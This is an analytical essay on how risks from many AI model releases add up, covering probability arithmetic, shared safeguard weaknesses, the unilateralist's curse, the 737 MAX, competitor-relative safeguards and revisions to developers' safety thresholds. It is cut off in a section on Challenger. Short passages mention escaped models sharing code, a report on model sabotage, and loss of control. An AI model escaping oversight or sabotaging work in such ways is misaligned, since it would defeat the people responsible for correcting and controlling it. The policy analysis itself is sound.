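An AI company's approval procedure covers only its own models, and usually one release at a time. Each release may add very little risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. But the public faces the risks from every developer's releases at once. The combined risk is easy to calculate if the individual risks are independent, but AI models often share users, attackers and safeguards.

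### Rare disasters and everyday harms

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it causes none is 1 − p. If n models carry the same risk and are independent, so that what happens with one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If twenty releases each carry an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year, their combined risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent a year. Over ten years, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

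Simple addition would give 2 percent and 20 percent. It is a good approximation while the total is small, but as the total grows it overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The sum still correctly gives the expected number of catastrophes over the decade, 0.2, because expected numbers add up whether or not the risks are independent.

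The 18 percent figure applies if twenty models are in service at any time. If developers released twenty new models every year and never withdrew an old one, 200 would be in service by the tenth year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade would then be about 67 percent. How long models stay in use can therefore matter more than the risk of any single release.

For frequent, smaller harms, the expected number is the rate of harm multiplied by the amount of use. If one exchange in 10 million is harmful and people have 5 billion exchanges a day with AI models, there are 500 harmful exchanges a day, or more than 180,000 a year. Only the count is informative here, because at least one harmful exchange is practically certain.

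Tests before release can barely detect harmful conversations that occur at a rate of one in 10 million. At that rate, a developer that ran a million test conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, it would need about 30 million conversations that resembled real use, with no harmful ones among them. The developer would probably learn the true count only by monitoring the model after release.

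*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) holds that an assessment must consider whether several minor risks could add up to a serious social impact. It must also consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are. For example, 500 bad replies a day spread across all users are a different problem from 500 a day to people who are thinking about suicide.

### When addition overstates the total

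Several models may offer the same help to the same attacker, in which case adding up their separate risks overstates the total. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 percent chance each year of attempting an attack and, if it tries, a 5 percent chance of succeeding without AI. Any one of five similar models would raise its chance of success to 15 percent. Each developer compares its model with a world without AI and correctly finds an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year (1 percent × 10 points). The five figures add up to 0.5 points, but the true total is 0.1 because the group gains nothing from having more than one of the models.

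A different baseline makes the sum too low instead. If each developer compares its model with a world where the other four are already on sale, each finds that its own model adds no risk. The sum is then zero, although the five models together still add 0.1 points. Adding up marginal risks measured against competitors' products therefore does not give the total risk.

With safeguards, the models' risks overlap only partly. Suppose each model has a 20 percent chance of helping the group despite its filters, and the group can try all five. If the filters fail independently, the group gets help with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. One model alone would add 0.02 points of risk, and five would add about 0.067. That is less than the 0.1 points from simple addition, but more than three times the risk from one model. Even a model with no new abilities can add risk, because it gives an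 attacker another set of filters to try.

Addition also overstates the total when a new model replaces an old one. If a developer's current model carries a risk of 0.10 percent a year and its successor carries 0.12 percent, the switch raises the total by 0.02 percentage points, to 0.12 percent, but adding the two risks would give 0.22 percent. The lower total is right only if the developer retires the old model. Anthropic, for example, kept Opus 4.8 running after it released Fable 5, partly to answer the requests that Fable 5's filters flagged.

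### When one flaw affects many models

Developers train models on similar data with similar methods, so some of the models' safeguards probably share weaknesses. Suppose ten models each have a 1 percent chance a year of a safeguard failure that causes $1 billion of damage. The table compares ten unrelated safeguards with one design that all ten models share, so that it fails in all of them or in none.

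| | Ten unrelated safeguards | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of any failure in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more failures | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Sharing a design leaves the average damage unchanged. It makes a year without any failure more likely, so a company that reported only the chance of "at least one failure" would make the shared design look safer. The difference is in the worst year, when the shared design causes $10 billion in damage. Ten failures at once may also do more than ten times the damage of one, and so raise the average too, if hospitals or repair teams cannot cope with them all.

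The average also rises when several safeguards on the same model share a weakness. Two filters that each miss 1 percent of attacks together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if the same attacks get past both. Anthropic's setting for contractor traffic created such a weakness by turning off both the biology filters and the logging.

### When addition understates the total

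Two models can be more dangerous together than their separate assessments suggest. Suppose an attacker must find a flaw in software and then write a program that exploits it, and has a 5 percent chance of managing each step without help. The chance of completing both is 0.25 percent. One company releases a model that raises the chance of finding a flaw to 50 percent, and another releases a model that does the same for writing the exploit. Either model alone raises the chance of completing both steps to 2.5 percent, but the two together raise it to 25 percent.

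| Available to the attacker | Find the flaw | Write the exploit | Complete the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | none |
| Flaw-finding model only | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.25 points |
| Exploit-writing model only | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.25 points |
| Both models | 50% | 50% | 25% | 24.75 points |

The separate increases add up to 4.5 points, less than a fifth of the actual combined increase. Even a company that assessed its own model honestly would miss the combined danger unless it also tested that model alongside the other company's.

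Adding up the accepted risks can also underestimate the total because one release can bring the next one forward. Suppose developers release a model every six months, and each release carries a one-off 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Over four years, eight releases carry a total risk of about 0.8 percent. Now suppose each model helps its developers build the next one faster, so that each wait is a tenth shorter than the last (6 months, then 5.4, then 4.9). Fifteen releases then fit into the same four years, and the total risk is about 1.5 percent, although no single release is riskier. If each model is also 20 percent riskier than the one before, the total is about 1.6 percent at the steady pace and about 7 percent at the accelerating one.

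These figures are exaggerated in some ways, because the waits cannot keep shrinking at that rate for long and faster research could also improve safeguards. But an assessment limited to what a model itself might do omits the extra releases. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the few published criteria that cover this problem, since a model can meet it by doubling the pace of progress.

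### One approval out of five

All these examples treat the risk of each release as known. In practice, developers estimate it with some error and then decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse what happens when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the step's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, one member approves the step with probability:

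p = 1 − F(−V)

When V is negative, every approval is a mistake. The chance that at least one of N members approves is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for independent catastrophes.

Suppose a release is truly harmful by one standard deviation of the estimation error, roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single developer would approve it 16 percent of the time. At least one of five developers would approve it 58 percent of the time, and at least one of ten 82 percent.

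Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the goods are worth. Everyone in their model is unbiased and wants the best for the world, but the most optimistic member decides for all. Self-interest makes the problem worse. If a commercial stake added half a standard deviation to each developer's estimate, a single developer would approve the harmful release 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84 percent of the time.

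The model fits best when a single release can't be undone, for example when a company publishes a dangerous AI system for anyone to download. It fits less well when the company can still withdraw the system. The 58 percent figure also depends on the five developers erring independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a mistaken release could fall back to 16 percent, but a mistake could then lead all five to release.

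Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers pool their evidence or defer to a law, a common institution or a majority vote. If the five developers followed the majority, the harmful release would go ahead about 3 percent of the time. Developers that cannot communicate could each require a higher estimate of a release's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values of releases vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone developer should act on any positive estimate. With two developers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above 1 standard deviation.

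Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection is persuasive against a general rule of conformity, but it is less persuasive for releases that could cause a catastrophe, because one mistake could outweigh the gains from many bold decisions.

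A veto creates the reverse problem. If five reviewers must all agree, and a release is truly beneficial by one standard deviation, at least one will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Giving more people the power to refuse is therefore easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones, where delay often does more harm than the risk itself.

### Why approved releases are riskier than their estimates

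A test that is right on average can still underestimate the risk of the models that pass. Of 100 hypothetical candidate models, half carry a true risk of 0.1 percent and half carry 1 percent. A test places each model in the right group 80 percent of the time and errs equally often in both directions. The developers release every model that the test rates at 0.1 percent.

| | True risk 0.1% | True risk 1% | Average estimate | Average true risk |
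|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 released models | 40 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 50 rejected models | 10 | 40 | 1% | 0.82% |
| All 100 candidates | 50 | 50 | 0.55% | 0.55% |

Across all the candidates, the average estimate equals the average true risk. Among the released models, the average true risk is 2.8 times the average estimate, because the threshold lets through dangerous models whose risk was underestimated and keeps out safe ones whose risk was overestimated. The developers' own estimates for the 50 released models add up to 5 percentage points, but the true total is 14.

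Repeated testing makes the gap larger. If developers gave every rejected model a second, independent test without changing it, a total of 48 safer models and 18 dangerous ones would pass. The average true risk of the released models would then be about 0.35 percent. Developers normally change something before they test again, so part of any improvement is real, but part may be luck. If the record shows only the passing result, readers can't tell how many attempts the model needed.

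The effect is strongest when tests are noisy and many models fall near the threshold. If every model were far below the threshold, it would exclude almost none of them, and the effect would be small. A safety margin reduces the effect, as does correcting the estimate for the test's known error rate. In this example, a developer that knew the test's accuracy and the mix of candidates could use 0.28 percent as the risk estimate for each released model. For catastrophic risks, nobody has the record of past failures needed to make that correction with confidence.

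### The 737 MAX

Aviation provides an example of a total that revealed a danger and still did not stop it. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused MCAS, an automatic control system, to push the nose down. On 3 December, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated the risk of further crashes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the formula behind the agency's method:

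fleet risk = expected number of times the fault occurs × chance that it leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

This gives the expected number of fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life if nobody corrects the fault. A similar formula uses the rate per flight-hour to calculate the risk to an individual on board.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes an FAA analysis that predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS, even after the FAA had reminded pilots how to respond. The analysis assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over a lifetime of about 45 years. Under the FAA's guideline for passenger airliners, a risk of 0.02 fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life may require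 corrective action. The prediction was about 770 times that level.

The risk on a single flight looked small. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would amount to one every 28 million flight-hours. A passenger on a two-hour flight would have had about a 1 in 14 million chance of being in one. The FAA's guideline for individual risk is 1 in 10 million per flight-hour, about three times the risk from this fault. An official who compared the fault only with that guideline would have seen no need to correct it. The risk was still far above the hourly limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, so the choice of hourly limit mattered as well.

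Total risk can also be low while the risk to each person exposed is high. Suppose three old aircraft each have 1,000 flying hours left, and a fault gives each a 1 in a million chance of crashing per hour. The expected number of crashes is 0.003, well within the fleet guideline, yet everyone on board faces ten times the individual risk limit. The FAA keeps a separate limit for individuals for such cases. Similarly, an AI model that only a few thousand people use during mental health crises could add little to a national total while putting each of them in serious danger.

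The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, a decision its head, Steve Dickson, later defended in Congress. According to Aerospace America, the agency had thought the emergency instructions it issued within days of the crash were enough for the time being. It expected Boeing to have a permanent fix by July 2019. This reasoning had some basis, because most of the predicted crashes were decades away and involved aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. If about 350 aircraft flew during the seven months before the fix, they would account for roughly 0.02 predicted crashes, or a 2 percent chance of one.

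Even this short-term risk was high by the FAA's standards. A 2 percent chance of a crash that kills about 190 people means about four expected deaths, and the agency's guideline for the period before a fix is three. The estimate also assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". If the estimate had assumed that one pilot in ten would fail to respond correctly, all the predicted totals would have been ten times higher. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the Lion Air crash and March 2019, when a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed everyone on board.

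After that crash, an FAA engineer drafted another analysis that put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the agency's guidelines, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The draft presumably used a different measure from the December lifetime figure, which was already hundreds of times its guideline.

The FAA's method did not require anyone to act on the December total. The guidance compares a single best estimate, with no range of uncertainty, with the guideline, and sets no level at which the agency must ground a fleet. Only the FAA's head can order a grounding. The House Transportation Committee could not establish which senior officials had known about the analysis, and the agency's top safety official told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details.

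The National Academies panel considers it critical that the FAA's head and senior staff see and understand the results, but it does not want a fixed number to trigger a grounding. The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, and the FAA agreed, HSToday reports. An AI developer that calculated the total of its accepted risks would need a similar rule about who must see it and respond.

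### Combining unlike harms

The FAA could count crashes and deaths, but an AI model may also invade privacy, discriminate against job applicants or help a hacker, and these harms have no common unit. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, 2024) examined how twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies and research institutes combine such risks. Most of the frameworks advise assessors to weigh the risks together but do not explain how. The few others give a numerical rule: average the scores, take the highest score, or add some groups of scores and subtract others.

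The choice of rule can reverse a decision. The table shows scores for three invented systems on five kinds of risk, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (unacceptable).

| System | Scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 3 |

Averaging the scores makes A look safer than B, although A has an unacceptable risk and B does not. Using the highest score avoids that mistake, but it treats B and C as equal even though B has four more moderate risks than C. The scores themselves are also doubtful. In one framework that Schmitz and colleagues examined, a decision with "little to no impact" on people's rights scores 1 point and one with a moderate impact scores 2, but no evidence establishes that a moderate impact is exactly twice as bad.

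A weighted sum lets assessors count some risks more heavily than others. The makers of a chatbot might give high weights to reliability and bias and a low weight to transparency, because they think harmful answers matter more than unexplained ones. The weights then determine how much extra bias a gain in reliability can offset, and the people harmed by the bias may not be the ones who benefit from the reliability.

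Offsetting one risk by reducing another is reasonable when the harms are alike and someone can measure both. If a new filter prevents 100 dangerous medical replies a month and causes 10 equally serious ones, the developer should install it. Offsetting everyday harms against catastrophes is much less safe. If each of the 500 harmful exchanges a day has a 1 percent chance of leading to a death, the expected toll is about 1,800 deaths a year. If the models also carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, that adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. By this arithmetic, cutting the chance of catastrophe to 0.08 percent saves 2,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify doubling the deaths from harmful exchanges.

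Nobody could verify such a cut, because the high end of Anthropic's published estimate for novel weapons was 400 times the low end, and a change of one-fifth is far smaller than that uncertainty. But the additional deaths from harmful exchanges would be real, and investigators could trace at least some of them. A developer could justify almost any everyday harm by claiming a small, unprovable reduction in catastrophic risk. Keeping separate totals for everyday harm and catastrophic risk would prevent this.

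A veto can also guard against bad trade-offs between risks. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sorts risks into dimensions and rates how much protection each one needs. If an unacceptable risk remains in any dimension rated medium or high, assessors must not call the system trustworthy, however well it does in the others. They may approve a system whose remaining risks are acceptable but not negligible only if they show that reducing one risk would worsen another and justify the priority they chose.

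This is a sensible answer to whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, a question Ziosi and colleagues found unsettled. But if each risk is only checked separately, a model with twenty risks just below the limit would pass, even if their combined risk were too high. The EU's AI Act addresses both problems, at least on paper, for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. *Acceptable Misalignment* notes that Article 9(5) requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. The provision does not specify how a provider should calculate the overall risk.

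Schmitz and colleagues propose that, for each use, such as reading medical scans, experts in ethics, law and the relevant field draw up a profile that weights each kind of risk and takes account of the benefits. An assessor could depart from the profile but would have to justify it. Separately, researchers would develop standard lists of technical faults, measurements and tests for each type of model, whatever its use. The profiles would make assessments of similar products comparable without forcing one formula on every product.

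The proposal is most convincing for a product with a single purpose, though Schmitz and colleagues say that even there, a weighted formula suited to each use needs more research. It works poorly for the general-purpose models that cause most of the concern about catastrophe. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and advise a lonely teenager, so no single profile can determine its weights. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and, for now, see tests of dangerous abilities and simulated attacks as the main methods for such models. They don't consider these methods sufficient, because the harm depends on how people use the model. Their proposal also assesses one system at a time, so it could not detect the danger when two companies' models each supply half of an attack.

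## Why the accepted level can rise from one release to the next

All these totals rest on the assumption that developers hold each release to the same standard. The standard can drop without anyone deciding to take more risk, and the total then grows faster. A developer might relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, rewrite a threshold that its models are approaching, or get used to a flaw that has not yet caused a disaster. Each of these can be reasonably defended, so outsiders can't assume that every such change is unjustified.

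### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research nonprofit GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen considered risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

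Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set fewer conditions. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model that is not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". Microsoft counts the help a model gives beyond what existing tools, including models that anyone can download, already give.

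If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, a filter won't stop them, but it will still cost money and frustrate biologists. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitively reasonable, but they doubt that a developer could apply it correctly.

Developers find it hard to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors' models are even harder to judge, because published scores may be incomplete or flattering and outsiders can't observe every safeguard. A developer that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

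Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a popular chatbot, but only 30 know about an unprotected competitor and can run it. If the chatbot's maker removes its filters to match, the number who can get help rises from 30 to 100.

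The argument also fails for accidents, because people harmed by bad medical advice were not looking for it and would not have gone to the riskier model to get it. Suppose a competitor handles 20 million health conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 0.5 percent of them, while a larger company handles 100 million with a rate of 0.1 percent. Each produces 100,000 dangerous replies a month. If the larger company lets its rate rise to 0.4 percent, it is still safer per conversation than its competitor, but the monthly total for the two companies rises from 200,000 to 500,000.

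The companies' clauses concern catastrophic harm, so they would not directly permit worse medical advice. The closest catastrophic equivalent is loss of control, which also becomes more likely as developers run a greater number of risky systems. Escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

Some comparisons with existing products are strict. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The AI clauses instead let a developer lower its safeguards because someone else has done worse, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept that.

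They also question whether a small marginal contribution excuses anyone. In their example, a worker works at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. A developer that installs a safeguard and later removes it may be in a worse legal position, because it can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

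### How a moving baseline adds up

Safety standards can fall suddenly if one developer drops its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that first developer would slow this down but not prevent it, since OpenAI could keep the promise by being only slightly more protective.

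Standards can also fall gradually, which is harder to notice. For example, five developers might in turn release models that each raise the total risk by 10 percent, with everyone treating the new total as the baseline for the next release.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase the developer reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
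| Third | 121 | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 133.1 | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 146.4 | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |

Every developer truthfully reports a 10 percent increase, but after five releases the total risk has risen by 61 percent (1.1⁵ = 1.61). The fifth release adds almost 50 percent more risk than the first because its 10 percent applies to a larger total. After 25 releases on the same terms, the total would be nearly eleven times the original.

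The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep". It describes a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, as the main alternative. If the limit were 10 percent above a fixed baseline, the first developer in the table would use up the whole allowance, and the others could release only models that added no risk.

The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without common standards. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are fair points, though they come from a body whose members would have to obey the limit. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to check.

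Under a moving baseline, risk rises when each developer may add to it, however slightly, and the next developer treats that addition as part of the baseline. A moving baseline can also lower risk. If each of the five developers had to leave the total 10 percent lower than they found it, the total would fall by 41 percent.

Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. For its novel weapons threshold, it compares what a team could do with a model to what the team could do in a world with only the best models of 2023, so a competitor's later release does not make the added ability look smaller. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may consider the risks other developers impose. If it relies on that argument while judging the industry's total risk to be high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what it gains by continuing, and what it has done to encourage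 regulation. Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 Risk Report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Publishing the absolute risk each time is the simplest protection against a gradual rise in the accepted level, although readers can't add up ratings such as "low".

### Anthropic's case for changing its promise

Anthropic relied more on comparisons with competitors over several versions of its policy. In 2023, it would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor that posed a serious risk failed to match its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.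 It also dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

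The argument depends on how much good the careful developer does by staying. Suppose five developers contribute equally to the total risk. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls by a fifth. Staying is safer only if the developer's research and example reduce the total by more than a fifth. If its customers would move to riskier competitors, a pause would reduce the total by less, which strengthens the case for staying. If a pause would persuade one competitor to stop too, staying would have to reduce the total by more than two-fifths. Anthropic has not published an estimate of its own effect on the total risk.

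Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty could therefore make the company's reports more honest.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led governments or competitors to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and defends the release will have less effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund also think a company that blames the collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

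Their view became more favourable as they studied the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the clause about competitors had always made the old promise conditional. They would rather have an honest policy than a commitment that nobody would follow. That is a good defence of the wording, but Anthropic's starting point has still changed. It used to start from strong future safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. For the most demanding ones, such as security against theft by leading states, it now starts lower and would adopt them only if competitors did or it had a clear lead.

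### Rewriting the threshold for novel weapons

A company can also accept more risk without mentioning competitors, by changing its definition of a dangerous model. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since 26 May, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now prevents such weapons. At the same time, Anthropic lowered the required damage to that of COVID-19 or worse.

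Some models would meet only one version, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What the model can do | February threshold | May threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Halve an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, though the team still needs a leading specialist | Met | Not met |
| Replace the specialist for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |
| Replace the specialist for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Met | Met |

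A model will probably help specialists well before it can replace them, so the revision most likely allows more capable models to stay below the threshold. Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason has some merit, because almost any good scientific assistant helps an expert team to some extent, and people can argue indefinitely about when the help becomes significant. Replacing a scarce specialist is a more definite event, and it would remove the obstacle that Anthropic considers most important.

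ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a policy-tracking website, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept when a model could meet the threshold under one wording but not the other. Anthropic made the change about two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, it had little to gain by avoiding the threshold, because crossing it would mainly have committed the company to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

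Google DeepMind has made a comparable change. In early 2025, its framework let it relax security for a model no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it. By September, the only condition on the other models was that they had weaker security, because higher security would then add little benefit. A competitor's model that had contributed to a disaster would have failed the earlier condition but could satisfy the later one. The same revision made another part of the framework stricter by removing a sentence that made Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

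### Telling learning from loosening

Companies in a field this young should revise their thresholds as they learn. A revision made long before a model approaches the threshold is more likely to reflect learning than one made when the evaluation results are almost complete. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

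Anthropic then narrowed the higher threshold. In April, it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. On 8 July, it added that steady overall progress would not meet it either, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might simply continue. Its next Risk Report described the situation as of 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unpublished version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. That is so close to two that small differences in the threshold's wording could decide whether it was met.

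In the same period, Anthropic published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 that its policy did not require, and in November it declared the higher threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Both actions count against reading this sequence as loosening, although the timing alone suggests it. A company interested only in avoiding the threshold would have waited for firmer evidence before declaring it met. But the declaration had limited consequences, because at that threshold the policy calls for better security, monitoring, testing and reporting, not a pause.

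The direction of the changes is also informative. If a company revises its rules only because of what it learns, some revisions should make them stricter. The table lists the main revisions that Anthropic has recorded and some that Williams and Freund identified.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; a threshold for autonomy now only prompts more tests | New threshold for AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards |
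| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; lower threshold for AI research removed | Risk Reports; new threshold for sabotage |
| April 2026 | Faster research alone does not meet the AI research threshold | Trust may request outside reviews |
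| May 2026 | Significant help to expert teams no longer meets the novel weapons threshold | Lower level of damage for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Steady progress does not meet the AI research threshold; fewer staff see the complete report | Redactions must be disclosed |

Anthropic has made its rules stricter in nearly every revision. Since 2026, however, the stricter changes have mostly concerned what it reports and who may review it, while the looser ones have mostly concerned what it promises to do and when. More disclosure helps outsiders notice a rising risk, but it does not stop the risk from rising.

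A good reason for a change is based on new evidence about the danger. Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders from a security standard in 2025 partly meets this test. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people getting unprotected access, more probably through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. But the timing was poor, because the change took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated that standard.

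A weaker reason for accepting more risk is that a rule proved hard to follow. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in training scale. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict models' abilities precisely enough to set such a margin. Both explanations are plausible, but uncertainty about how large a safety margin should be is normally a reason to make it larger.

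The most decisive check would be to apply both the old and new rules to the new model. If a developer published both results for one or two releases after each revision, readers could see whether the change had affected a decision. This would take little extra work, because the company already has the evidence. Anthropic's August report already includes sections on both changed thresholds, where the comparison could go. OpenAI could do the same for Astra when it finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

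### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

People can also come to accept more risk while the written rules stay the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalisation of deviance. People see something that departs from what they expected, find reasons to accept it, and then treat it as normal when they judge the next departure.

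The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. The shuttle returned safely from its second flight, in November 1981, but engineers then found that gas had eroded one of the rings.

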